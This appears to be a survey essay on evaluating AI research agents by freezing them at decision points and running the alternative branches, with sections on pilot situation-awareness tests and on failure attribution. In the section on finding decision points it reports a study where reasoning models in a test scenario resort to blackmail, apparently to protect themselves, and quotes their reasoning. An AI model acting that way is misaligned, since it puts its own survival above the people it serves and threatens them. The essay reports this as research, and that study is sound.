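# Testing the Research Judgment of AI Agents by Freezing Them at Decision Points and Running the Alternatives

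## Asking a frozen agent to choose, and running the alternatives

A research agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that uses tools in a loop to work on an open-ended research task. It reads files, writes code, runs an experiment, looks at the result and decides what to try next, often for hours without a person stepping in. Developers usually judge such an agent by the score of its final output. Nobody can tell from that score alone whether the agent made good decisions along the way.

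One way to test the decisions themselves is to stop the agent at a point where it could go several ways, ask it to pick one, and then run all of them from that point. The pick was good if the chosen direction does well when followed. This takes a lot of resources, and most studies so far have used substitutes that need fewer.

### What a final score hides

A trajectory is the full ordered record of one run, including everything the agent saw, thought and did. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 trajectories in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. In each, an agent had ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to improve a language model by training it further. The average trajectory contained about four training runs and fourteen evaluations, along with the agent's reasoning, its code, the error messages and the repairs.

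A poor score at the end of such a run can have several causes. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Centric Research* that a run can fail at different points in its sequence of choices, and that tool use and execution also affect the outcome. Lim and colleagues describe a case in which execution lowered the score. An agent had trained two versions of a model to solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and they solved one and two problems out of 30. The agent then found that a settings file was cutting off every answer at 2,048 tokens (word pieces). Once this was corrected, both versions solved seven, with no change to the training method.

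Luck also affects an agent's score. When the same team ran one agent three times on one programming task, with the same model, hardware and time limit, its scores averaged 32.0% with a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

For a run that never changes its strategy, Lim and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

V* − V(τ) = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V(τ)]

Here V* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) is the best score reachable with the strategy the agent started with, and V(τ) is the score the run got. The first bracket is the score lost by choosing that strategy, and the second is the score lost by carrying it out imperfectly. The second bracket also includes the effect of luck. We can observe only V(τ) from a single run, so learning the other two quantities requires running options the agent did not try.

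Holding execution constant partly solves this problem. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the tested model only describes experiments and interprets their results, while one fixed coding agent does all the programming. This removes differences in coding skill from the comparison between models, but the score still covers all the choices in a run together, so it can't show which one went wrong.

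### A model with a damaged embedding table

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real choice of this kind, taken from old runs to build a benchmark. The agent had to repair a language model whose embedding table someone had corrupted. An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers that the rest of the model can compute with. This model also used the table to turn its results back into tokens, so the damage affected both input and output. The rest of the model was intact.

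Validation loss measures the damage and is high when the model predicts unseen text badly. The healthy model had a loss of about 2.55 and the damaged one about 10.5. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. The agent could train on supplied text and consult a smaller, undamaged model, but it could not download weights or data. The task's score was log(validation loss − 1.5), where lower is better.

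By step 73 the agent had tried filling the table with fresh random numbers, which made things worse (11.50). It then listed other options, including training the table, which had timed out in earlier attempts, and using the small model's table as a guide. When it compared the two tables, it noticed that the damaged table's entries were on average about half as long as the small model's (1.92 against 3.96), and it suspected that someone had scaled the damaged table down.

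The agent could now fine-tune the damaged table, training it alone on the supplied text while leaving the rest of the model fixed. Or it could sweep the scale by multiplying the whole table by a range of factors, measuring the loss for each and keeping the best factor. Both options are sensible. The scale sweep follows directly from what the agent had just seen, and it takes little compute.

### The procedure, step by step

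A full test of this choice would go as follows.

1. The experimenter locates a decision point, a step at which two or more different directions were open and the choice could change the outcome. Here it comes after the agent has compared the two tables.

2. The experimenter saves the state: the files, the running processes, the condition of the tools and the agent's context, which is the text the model has in front of it. For the repair task this includes the damaged model, the scripts written so far and the time remaining.

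3. Someone writes the options as short, neutral descriptions of what to do next. "Fine-tune the table" and "sweep its scale" would each get a sentence or two in the same tone.

4. The experimenter shows the tested model the prefix, which is the part of the trajectory before the decision point, and requires it to pick one option. This is a forced-choice probe. The model sees nothing of what came later. The experimenter can also ask nothing at all and watch what the agent does when it simply carries on, which is a free continuation.

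5. The experimenter forks the run, restoring the saved state once for each option and starting a separate run from each copy.

6. An agent follows each branch to its end. Whichever agent does this work, with its settings, is the continuation policy, and one complete run of a branch is a rollout. Because a single rollout may be lucky or unlucky, each branch needs several.

7. The experimenter averages the final scores of each branch's rollouts to estimate what the option was worth.

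8. The experimenter compares the worth of the option that the tested model picked with the worth of the others.

Asking the agent to choose and running the alternatives are separate steps. If the continuation policy is a fixed agent rather than the model under test, the tested model's answer does not affect how the branches turn out. The same set of rollouts can then be used to score any number of models, including ones released later.

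### Branch value, gap and regret

Step 7 needs an exact statement of what the average is an average of. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, supply one. Their agents answer questions by searching through documents, but the definition fits research just as well:

Q(h, a) = E[Y | h, do(a), μ]

Here, h is the history, meaning the task and everything the agent had done and seen up to the decision point, and a is the option. Y is the final score, counted so that higher is better, and E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the rest of the run could go. The vertical bar means "given", and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the continuation policy. So the value of option a at history h is the average final score when someone carries out a from that history and μ completes the run.

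The term do(a) means that the action is actually carried out, not just considered. It also distinguishes an experiment from a search through old records. Past runs in which an agent decided to fine-tune the table might be the ones with the most time left, or the ones where the training script already worked, and those advantages would partly explain their good scores. In a fork, the experimenter assigns the option, much as researchers assign a drug in a clinical trial, and everything before it is the same in both branches. Meng and colleagues also restore parts of the environment that the agent cannot see, such as the search tool's internal counters.

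The gap between options a and b is the difference of their values, Q(h, a) − Q(h, b). Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the one chosen:

regret(a) = max Q(h, b) − Q(h, a), with the maximum taken over all options b on the list

Choosing the best option gives a regret of zero. With two options, the regret of a wrong choice is the difference between their values. With more than two, regret distinguishes small mistakes from large ones. If three options are worth 70, 68 and 40, the regret is 2 points for choosing the second and 30 for choosing the third.

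Nobody can observe Q directly. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), a study of agents that play visual games, has a clean version of the estimate. The experimenters restore the same game state for each candidate move, let one frozen policy play on, and average the score gained over K continuations:

Q̂(a) = (1/K) × (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K)

Each G is the gain from one continuation. Every continuation stops after a set number of decisions, so the estimate covers only that stretch of play. A research test that cuts its branches short has the same limit.

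### What 7.38 and 10.15 can tell

In the embedding case, the record holds one attempt in each direction. The agent that fine-tuned the table trained it for 200 iterations and reached a validation loss of 7.3821. The agent that swept the scale got a loss of 10.1482 with its best version. Using natural logarithms, the task scores are about 1.77 for fine-tuning and 2.16 for the scale sweep. If these figures were branch values, picking the scale sweep would have a regret of about 0.39.

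The pair does show that fine-tuning was feasible despite the earlier timeouts and that it removed a good part of the damage. The scale sweep removed almost none, because a sweep changes only a single number for the whole table. If the corruption had been a simple rescaling, the right factor would have brought the loss back to about 2.55, but the best factor tried left the model barely better than guessing. Repeating the sweep would probably give much the same figure, since it involves little randomness.

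Branch value, however, includes everything that happens after the choice. An agent that finished the sweep quickly, saw 10.15 and switched to fine-tuning with hours left might do as well as one that fine-tuned from the start, in which case the true gap would be close to zero. Fine-tuning could also have timed out again with another agent, or gone well below 7.38 with more than 200 iterations. One attempt at each option doesn't show how much the results vary.

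The two attempts also may not have started level. They were separate runs by the same model, which Pan and colleagues matched at a comparable point. The prefix in their question comes from the run that went on to fine-tune, while the scale sweep happened in the other run, which had its own files and history. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of the agent's other idea, using the small model's table as a guide. So 7.38 against 10.15 supports "fine-tuning did better here", but it can't be used to calculate regret, because nobody knows what the best option was worth.

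### Where the right answer comes from

Marking a choice right or wrong requires some account of how the alternatives would have turned out, which can come from three sources.

The most direct method is to rerun the branches from a saved state, as in the procedure above. This is already common outside research tasks, mostly to produce training data. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a data-collection program for agents that use software tools restores the same environment before each of three alternative decisions, and the same model finishes the task after each one. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks the trajectories of software engineering agents at up to four decisions each.

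Two studies avoid the compute needed for new runs by using outcomes already on record. Pan and colleagues look for past attempts at the same task that diverged, and they label as correct the direction whose attempt ended better. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), a study of agents that improve recommender systems, the tested policies choose among experiments from an archive and receive the archived results. Neither method has a result for a direction that nobody tried.

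The remaining source is a judge that knows how the session turned out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used 129 moments at which a company researcher, working with its model Claude, had gone off on a detour. Various models saw the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude that could also see the rest of the session then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Nobody carried out the model's proposal, so the verdict rests on the judge's opinion of what would have happened.

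Some tests don't use outcomes. Zeng and colleagues use a program to generate 2,000 research situations and take the correct answers from written rules, so a high score means that an agent's answers match the rules.

Most published tests of research choices rely on recorded outcomes or on an informed judge. Several recent studies come close to rerunning the branches. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents each proposed and ranked five small experiments, and a separate agent then attempted all five. This supplies outcomes for the rejected options, but the agents chose at the start, after reading a paper, rather than in the middle of a run. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) forks research agents mid-run, four at a time from a shared workspace. However, it does this to keep the best branch and reach a higher final result, and each new branch starts with an empty context, so the agent that made the earlier decisions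 is not preserved.

Lim and colleagues went back to a checkpoint in each of three finished research runs in which an agent had kept to supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). They told the agent to switch to a named alternative built on reinforcement learning (training by reward). With the same remaining budget, the agent scored 65.20% on school mathematics after switching, compared with 47.76% in the original run, and 62.8% on programming, compared with 52.0%. On AIME 2025, it solved two of 30 problems after switching and none in the original run. In these comparisons, only the alternative was rerun from the checkpoint, and only once. The researchers also chose the checkpoints and alternatives after the original runs had ended. In another rerun from the programming run, they asked the agent only to reconsider. It stayed with supervised fine-tuning and scored 31.7%, about 20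 points below the original run, which used the same broad method. That difference is larger than the 10.8 points between the two strategies on programming.

*ScienceFlow* (2026), a research agent from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, has many of the features that a fuller test would need. It archives research states, each with its files, memory, validation results and a record of the resources used, and can restore any of them. After each stretch of work, the agent decides whether to continue from the current state or an archived one, and whether to extend the old route or take a new one. It does this to find the best solution within its budget. Time and compute used since a state was archived still count after the agent returns to it, so a second branch from that state has a smaller remaining budget than the first had. A fair comparison would have to give both branches the same budget.

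## The freeze-and-ask method in studies of pilots and controllers

Since the late 1980s, researchers have stopped pilots and air traffic controllers in the middle of a task to ask what they know about the situation. In a forced-choice probe, researchers instead ask the AI agent which option it would choose. With either method, the stop or the question may change what the researcher wants to measure.

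### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness is an operator's understanding of a changing situation and of where it is heading. Air traffic controllers call it "the picture", according to Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*. Mica Endsley, whose account of it is the most widely used, divides it into three levels. For a controller, questions at each level might look like this:

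- Perception is noticing the relevant facts. Which of these two flights is lower?
- Comprehension is understanding what the facts mean together. Which aircraft is not following its instructions?
- Projection is anticipating what comes next. Will these two flights come close enough that the controller has to keep them apart?

The perception and projection questions are close to ones that Durso and colleagues used. In an earlier experiment with chess players, members of the same group found that understanding of the current position separated novices from stronger players, but not intermediate players from masters. Questions about the future of the game did separate intermediate players from masters.

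### Blanking the displays

Researchers normally run Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in a simulator. Before the session, they analyse the operator's goals to work out what he or she needs to know, and write questions about it. The operator then flies the aircraft or directs the traffic as usual. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the simulation freezes and the displays go blank. The operator answers a batch of questions from what he or she knows at that point, and the simulation resumes. The researchers score the answers by comparing them with the actual state of the simulation, as *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes.

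*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a short guide to the method, explains that the freeze lets researchers question people during the task rather than afterwards, when they forget things, reconstruct them and generalise too much.

The details of the procedure affect the results. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 earlier reviews and collects the published rules. The first freeze should come at least three minutes into a session, and later ones should follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each should last at most two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions covering all three levels. Participants need three to five practice sessions beforehand. Researchers should not add up scores across levels or across freezes.

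Studies often depart from these rules. In the flight-simulator experiment in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants turned away from the displays and answered 38 written questions over six freezes. But the freezes could last five minutes, and they came at fixed points, after each part of the flight examination, which made them easier to anticipate. The researchers also summed all the correct answers into one score, which can't show whether a pilot had missed a fact or misjudged what would follow from it.

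### Leaving the displays on

Durso's group developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the task continues and all the usual information stays in view. They reasoned that operators may not need to remember a fact if they know where to find it. A controller can look up an aircraft's call sign on the screen, for example. Because most people can answer correctly with the screen in front of them, SPAM mainly measures how quickly they answer.

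In the 1999 study, twelve experienced controllers, all working as instructors, directed simulated traffic under both methods. Each 30-minute session contained six questions, three about the present and three about the future, each with two possible answers. For SPAM, the controller's telephone line rang and an experimenter read out the question. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer. For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the controller turned away from the radar screen to answer on the laptop. The researchers asked only one question per freeze, far fewer than the published rules recommend.

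They then tried to predict each controller's efficiency, measured by the number of actions still needed at the end to move every flight out of the sector. SAGAT answers and the controller's own rating of effort together accounted for 74% of the variation in this number. SPAM response times to questions about the future accounted for about 13%.

On SAGAT, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left over, but, oddly, those who did better on questions about the present had more. The four who were good only on the present had 24 actions left on average, and the two who were good only on the future had eight. Durso and colleagues suggest that attention to the present may come at the expense of the future. Groups of four and two people are too small to establish that, and the researchers used a lenient threshold (p < 0.15) for admitting predictors.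 The result is still a reason to separate the two kinds of question, since a test with only questions about the present could have ranked these controllers in the wrong order.

### Endsley's comparison of the two methods

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, later compared SAGAT with SPAM across the published research. The number of studies varies by question. Moens and colleagues report most of the results, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) report the correlations in a critique, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*.

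| Question | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the method detect an expected difference in awareness? | 85.5% of 152 studies | 64% |
| How many studies found that it harmed performance or raised workload? | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| What was the average correlation with performance, counting only results at or near statistical significance? | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The expected differences in the top row include those between experts and beginners, and between good and poor displays. The figure rose to 94% among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley prescribes, with real freezes and enough participants.

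Moens and colleagues conclude from this evidence that SAGAT is the best-supported measure available. They also note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, its inventor. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which reduces the concern about bias, but Endsley still decided how to count the results.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a freeze disturbs the task. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reports two experiments in which the interruptions did not affect normal behaviour, and none of the 11 studies counted found a statistically significant effect. Bakdash and colleagues object that this kind of count treats a non-significant result as no effect. Studies in this field are often small, so they could easily miss a modest effect, but the evidence makes it unlikely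 that freezes greatly harm performance in a simulator.

Moens and colleagues regard it as an open question whether freezes change awareness itself. An operator might perform just as well after a freeze while paying attention to different things.

That could happen because the questions act as cues. Moens and colleagues describe the argument that a question can prompt people to recall something they were not thinking about, or make it seem more important. A pilot who has just answered a question about fuel may watch the fuel gauge more closely for the rest of the flight. Random timing and a wide range of questions make it harder to prepare for the next freeze, but they do not prevent a question from reminding the person answering it of something.

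Critics also suspect that blank displays turn SAGAT into a memory test. Endsley's 1995 experiments found no sign that the limits of human memory impaired the method, and the later meta-analysis found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time. These findings don't answer the point about call signs, because a controller who sensibly leaves a detail on the screen will lose marks for not knowing it, even with a good memory.

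The relationship with performance has drawn the most detailed criticism. Endsley's average correlations included only positive results that were statistically significant or close to it (p < 0.10). When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the 46 source papers, the average across all measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

Endsley also gave a paper full marks for prediction if it contained at least one significant correlation. Bakdash and colleagues show why this is too generous. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in their set. A single test then has a 41% chance of reaching significance. If the study reports three independent tests, the chance that at least one succeeds is

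1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

A study can therefore double its chance of full marks by reporting more results. Endsley selected results this way because not every kind of awareness matters to every measure of performance. That is true, but it is circular to choose the relevant pairs by whether they turned out significant. The sensitivity figures use a similar at-least-one rule, so they may be too high as well.

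A fuller meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2022) covered 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, or about 7% of the variation in performance, and individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. Awareness seems to help performance, but usually not enough for a score on these questions to replace a measure of performance.

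### From operators to software agents

Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) used SAGAT on software, putting its questions to computational models much as others had put them to people. Studies that freeze a language-model agent mid-task and question it this way are harder to find.

Part of the difficulty is that "situational awareness" has another meaning in AI safety. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) explains that it refers there to a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, and its ability to act on that knowledge. The same survey describes a benchmark called SA-Bench that does cover perception, comprehension and projection. *AI Awareness* (2025) says that studies of language models assess the observable results of these processes rather than the processes themselves.

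We therefore mostly have to infer what a test of research agents can borrow from SAGAT. Unannounced timing should carry over, because an agent that expects a question at a certain step might prepare for it, which would alter the prefix. Writing the questions in advance should also carry over, because it stops the experimenter from tailoring them to a particular model's latest output.

Checking answers against the facts also partly carries over. An experimenter could ask the agent that was repairing the damaged embedding table for the average length of the table's entries, whether a wrong scale could explain the damage, and what validation loss a scale sweep would reach. These questions roughly match perception, comprehension and projection. The trajectory already contains the length, 1.92, but the loss of 10.15 was known only after someone ran the sweep. A simulator records the present state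 at every freeze, whereas the experimenter has to run the branches to learn which research direction is better.

Awareness and performance are only weakly linked in people, which is another reason to run the alternatives. An agent could describe its situation perfectly and still choose a poor experiment.

The timing of the stops also has to change. SAGAT stops at random moments, but a test of choices has to stop at decision points, and finding those takes separate work.

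The largest difference is that software can be copied. The experimenter can save the agent's state, question a copy and discard it, while the original continues without having seen the question. This removes the objection that a freeze disturbs the rest of the task. The experimenter can also put each question to a fresh copy, so that no question gives a hint about the next. Putting the same question to many copies shows how much the answers vary, whereas a pilot would remember having heard it before.

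Cueing remains a problem even when researchers question a copy of the agent. A list of options may include an idea that the agent would not have had, and the copy's answer may differ from what the original goes on to do.

Blanking the display has no direct counterpart either. The text in a language model's context serves as both its display and much of its memory of the run, so deleting the text to hide the display would erase that memory too. Questioning an agent with its context intact is closer to SPAM, since the information stays in view. The experimenter could block the agent's tools while it answers, so that it can't reopen files or run a quick check, but the agent could still reread everything in its context.

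## Finding the points where a run could have gone another way

Most steps in a long run offer no real choice, such as listing a folder, repairing a broken import or waiting for training to finish. Other steps look decisive but change little. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models in a test scenario where they sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. When the researchers removed sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" from the models' written reasoning and let the models carry on, the outcomes barely changed. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

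### A test for a real decision point

A step is a real decision point if it meets two conditions:

- The options are live, meaning that the agent sometimes takes each of them from this prefix.
- The choice is consequential, meaning that the branch values differ.

In symbols, for two options a and b at history h:

π(a | h) ≥ p, π(b | h) ≥ p and |Q(h, a) − Q(h, b)| ≥ δ

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes option a, and Q is the branch value. The experimenter sets the thresholds p and δ in advance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same test to single tokens. It considers only tokens the model gives a probability of at least 5%, and counts a fork only if the mix of final answers shifts by more than a set distance.

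Without the requirement that options be live, almost any step would qualify, because an experimenter can always invent something that would change the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of forcing the word "coconut" into a story, which would change the story but wouldn't show how the model normally writes. Options that don't come from the model can also understate how much a step matters. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the effect was close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail.

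In the embedding-table case, two runs of the same model made different choices at comparable points, so the model could probably have chosen either option. But one run of each option isn't enough to tell whether the choice affected the outcome.

### Resampling from successive steps

The most direct method needs a finished run and the ability to resume it from any step. The experimenter restarts the run many times from each step and records how each restart ends. A step changed the run's likely outcome if restarts from just after it produce a different mix of endings than restarts from just before it.

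Bigelow and colleagues looked for such points in GPT-3.5's answers on seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they took every likely token, up to ten, and had the model complete the answer 30 times from each. They then used a statistical model to detect abrupt shifts in the final answers. On one question, the most common final answer was the actress Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the 34th token. There the model began to name Mia Sara, incorrectly, as an actress born on a certain date, and from then on almost every completion ended with Mia Sara. The share of questions with at least one such shift ranged from none in a coin-flipping task to 63% in a task that involved joining the last letters of names.

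Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences, which are closer in size to an agent's steps. They took ten mathematics problems that a reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and ran 100 rollouts from each sentence. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

importance(S) = D[ p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

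where S is the original sentence and T is a replacement with a different meaning, which the model wrote when it resumed from just before S. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they move apart. The replacement has to differ in meaning because a model that starts again often writes the same thing in other words. An experimenter who resamples a research agent has the same problem, and needs to sort the new actions by direction before comparing outcomes.

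In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It started towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four binary digits, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal first, and its chance rose sharply. Interrupting the model at each sentence and making it answer did not reveal this rise, because the new plan helped only after the calculation. An agent's current best guess is therefore a poor substitute for letting the run continue.

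Sentences in which a model planned or reversed an earlier step had more effect than those in which it calculated. This suggests looking for decision points where an agent changes its plan, although the evidence comes mainly from 20 solutions by one model.

An idea can also return after the experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer came back, and counted the attempts this took. Planning sentences in the blackmail scenario stood out only after this correction; before it, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. If a research agent passes over fine-tuning at step 73 but begins it at step 80, a small gap in branch value is correct, because the choice at step 73 made little difference.

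The main obstacle is how much computing the search requires. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each answer, or roughly $2. The average solution in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one solution would take more than 14,000 continuations. A research agent's continuations include experiments as well as text. Suppose a ten-hour run has 50 evenly spaced candidate steps, and the experimenter continues five times from each. The average continuation would take five hours, so the search would take 1,250 hours of computing before the test itself began.

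The experimenter could use fewer runs by resampling from a few widely spaced steps first, then from the steps between any two whose outcomes differ, though this can miss two shifts that cancel out. In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues instead collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, continued only once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar content. This method shows which kinds of step tend to affect the outcome, but not whether a particular step affected it.

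With few continuations per step, chance differences can look like real shifts. The method also works only if outcomes vary. If an agent fails a task every time, resampling finds no decision points, even if there was a better option it never tried.

### The agent's own uncertainty

A cheaper method looks only at the next action. The experimenter needs the prefix and either the model's token probabilities or permission to sample from it repeatedly. With repeated sampling, he or she asks for the next action perhaps 20 times, sorts the results by direction and calculates the entropy:

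H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy H is zero if all 20 samples go the same way and one bit if they split evenly between two directions. Measuring it doesn't require running any branches, only generating a small amount of text per step. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* chooses where to fork software engineering agents by combining entropy with the type of tool in use.

Entropy shows whether an agent could plausibly have chosen differently, but not whether the choice matters. An agent may be evenly divided between two plotting libraries that would work equally well. The method works best as a filter for choosing where to use compute on resampling.

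The timing of the measurement matters too. In the Mia Sara example, the model's confidence in its eventual answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so a late measurement would have missed the early uncertainty. Agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, and the choice may already be settled by the end of it, so sampling should begin before the reasoning starts.

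### Asking another model for the turning point

Another approach is to have a second model read the transcript and identify where the run could have gone differently. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses this to find failures in customer-service agents. Its "junction chooser" reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls, and returns the number of one customer message and a short reason why changing it would alter the agent's behaviour. The system restores the state from just before that message, replaces it with a different message and lets the agent continue. Choosing the junctions and writing the new messages accounted for at most 0.2% of the total cost of evaluating a leading model.

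The evidence that the chosen junctions are good ones is weak. With 12 runs per task, the researchers found 13.6 failures per 100,000 agent tokens when every run started from the beginning, and 15.1 when four of the 12 branched from a chosen junction. Some of this gain may come from reusing the start of an earlier conversation, which saves tokens wherever the junction is. The number of tasks with at least one failure fell from 78 to 75, and exceeded 78 only when the system also steered what the customer said.

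A second model can detect a change of plan, which entropy cannot show. But it has to predict the consequences from the text, and it may favor steps that sound dramatic. If it is given the whole transcript, including the ending, it may pick whatever came just before the run went wrong.

### Looking for the step that caused a failure

A larger body of work asks a narrower question, known as failure attribution: which step made this run fail? Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, supplied the standard definition and a dataset, Who&When. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

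t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, τ is the original trajectory, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Three experts made the labels by reading the logs of 184 failures, without running the experiment that the definition describes. This took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

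The method that takes the least compute is usually to have a model read the transcript of a failed run once and name the step that caused the failure. In 2025, the best method tested on a dataset of labelled transcripts named the labelled step 14.2% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same dataset. The best accuracy was 52% on short transcripts, averaging nine steps, and 39% on longer ones, averaging 29. The reported percentages imply that the test included only 28 long transcripts, so each one changes the accuracy on long transcripts by 3.6 points.

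Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. On short transcripts, one model named the right step at best 21% of the time when asked, while a classifier reading its activations found it 44% of the time. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be getting the model to report information that is already in its activations.

High accuracy on such a benchmark can also come from how its labels are distributed. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) show that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, is right 67–96% of the time on the data they examined. Many of the failures in that data are omissions, in which the agent gives up. No single step ruins such a run, so by convention the label goes where the agent gave up, near the end. When they used replay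 to look for a step after which the correct actions could no longer succeed, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the run's content.

Planting errors does not avoid the problem. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a benchmark whose creators inserted one error into each run. In one part of the benchmark, the agent's reasoning stops after the error, so picking the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

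Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that labels based on reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite an earlier study that classed failure to verify work as a type of error, though it was also frequent in successful runs. They propose changing the suspected cause and running the agent again.

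In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) rerun the agents to find where a failed run went wrong. A model given the correct answer to the task goes through the run from the beginning and proposes a corrected action at each step, and the rest of the run is simulated again from there. The first step where the correction leads to success becomes the label, so a long run can need dozens of reruns. The researchers also planted errors in successful runs. They trained a small model on more than 2,000 labelled runs of both kinds, and it beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

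The weakness of this search is that a rerun may succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often that happens, using 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The experimenters restore the state before that step, substitute the action and let the original agent finish five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and the score is the difference between the two success rates.

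When they replayed the original action from a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded with no correction at all. Canale and Soulis also cite another dataset, in which only 6.9% of unguided reruns did. If each rerun has the same independent chance of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one lucky success in the first five steps is

1 − (1 − 0.069)⁵ ≈ 0.30 or 1 − (1 − 0.277)⁵ ≈ 0.80

A search that stops at the first successful rerun will therefore tend to attribute the failure to a step that is too early, unless it repeats each rerun and compares it with a placebo.

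In *ReplayRCA*, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 points over the placebo. Two models chose the same step 62% of the time, and one model, asked again about the same runs, repeated its choice 74% of the time. How often a model agreed with the others was only loosely related to how well it fixed runs. The model that most often chose the consensus step ranked eighth at fixing them. In one run, seven models replaced the email the agent had sent at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, although the placebo at that step had succeeded three times out of five.

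Even a verified repair point may not be a decision point. It shows that some correction would have helped, but the correction may be one the agent would never have made, or it may only fix a slip such as a mistyped number. Failure attribution also requires a line between success and failure, and most research tasks give a score with no natural cut-off. It also leaves out successful runs, which have decision points too.

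### Usefulness in isolation and measured effect

Reading a step on its own and judging whether it looks useful takes little effort. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) compared such judgments with measured effects in an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. To measure each document's effect, the researchers deleted it at the step where the agent had read it, kept everything before it and replayed the rest of the run.

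They measured the effect of deleting a document by adding up the changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. They judged the document's usefulness in isolation by giving the question to a model with no history and checking whether the document improved its answer. Over 23,322 observations, the correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which is practically zero.

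One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so it didn't help a model that saw only that document. The agent, however, needed her name for its next search. The researchers call such a document bridge evidence, and they put 35.7% of the documents in this category. Similarly, a small diagnostic experiment can show a researcher what to try next without changing the score.

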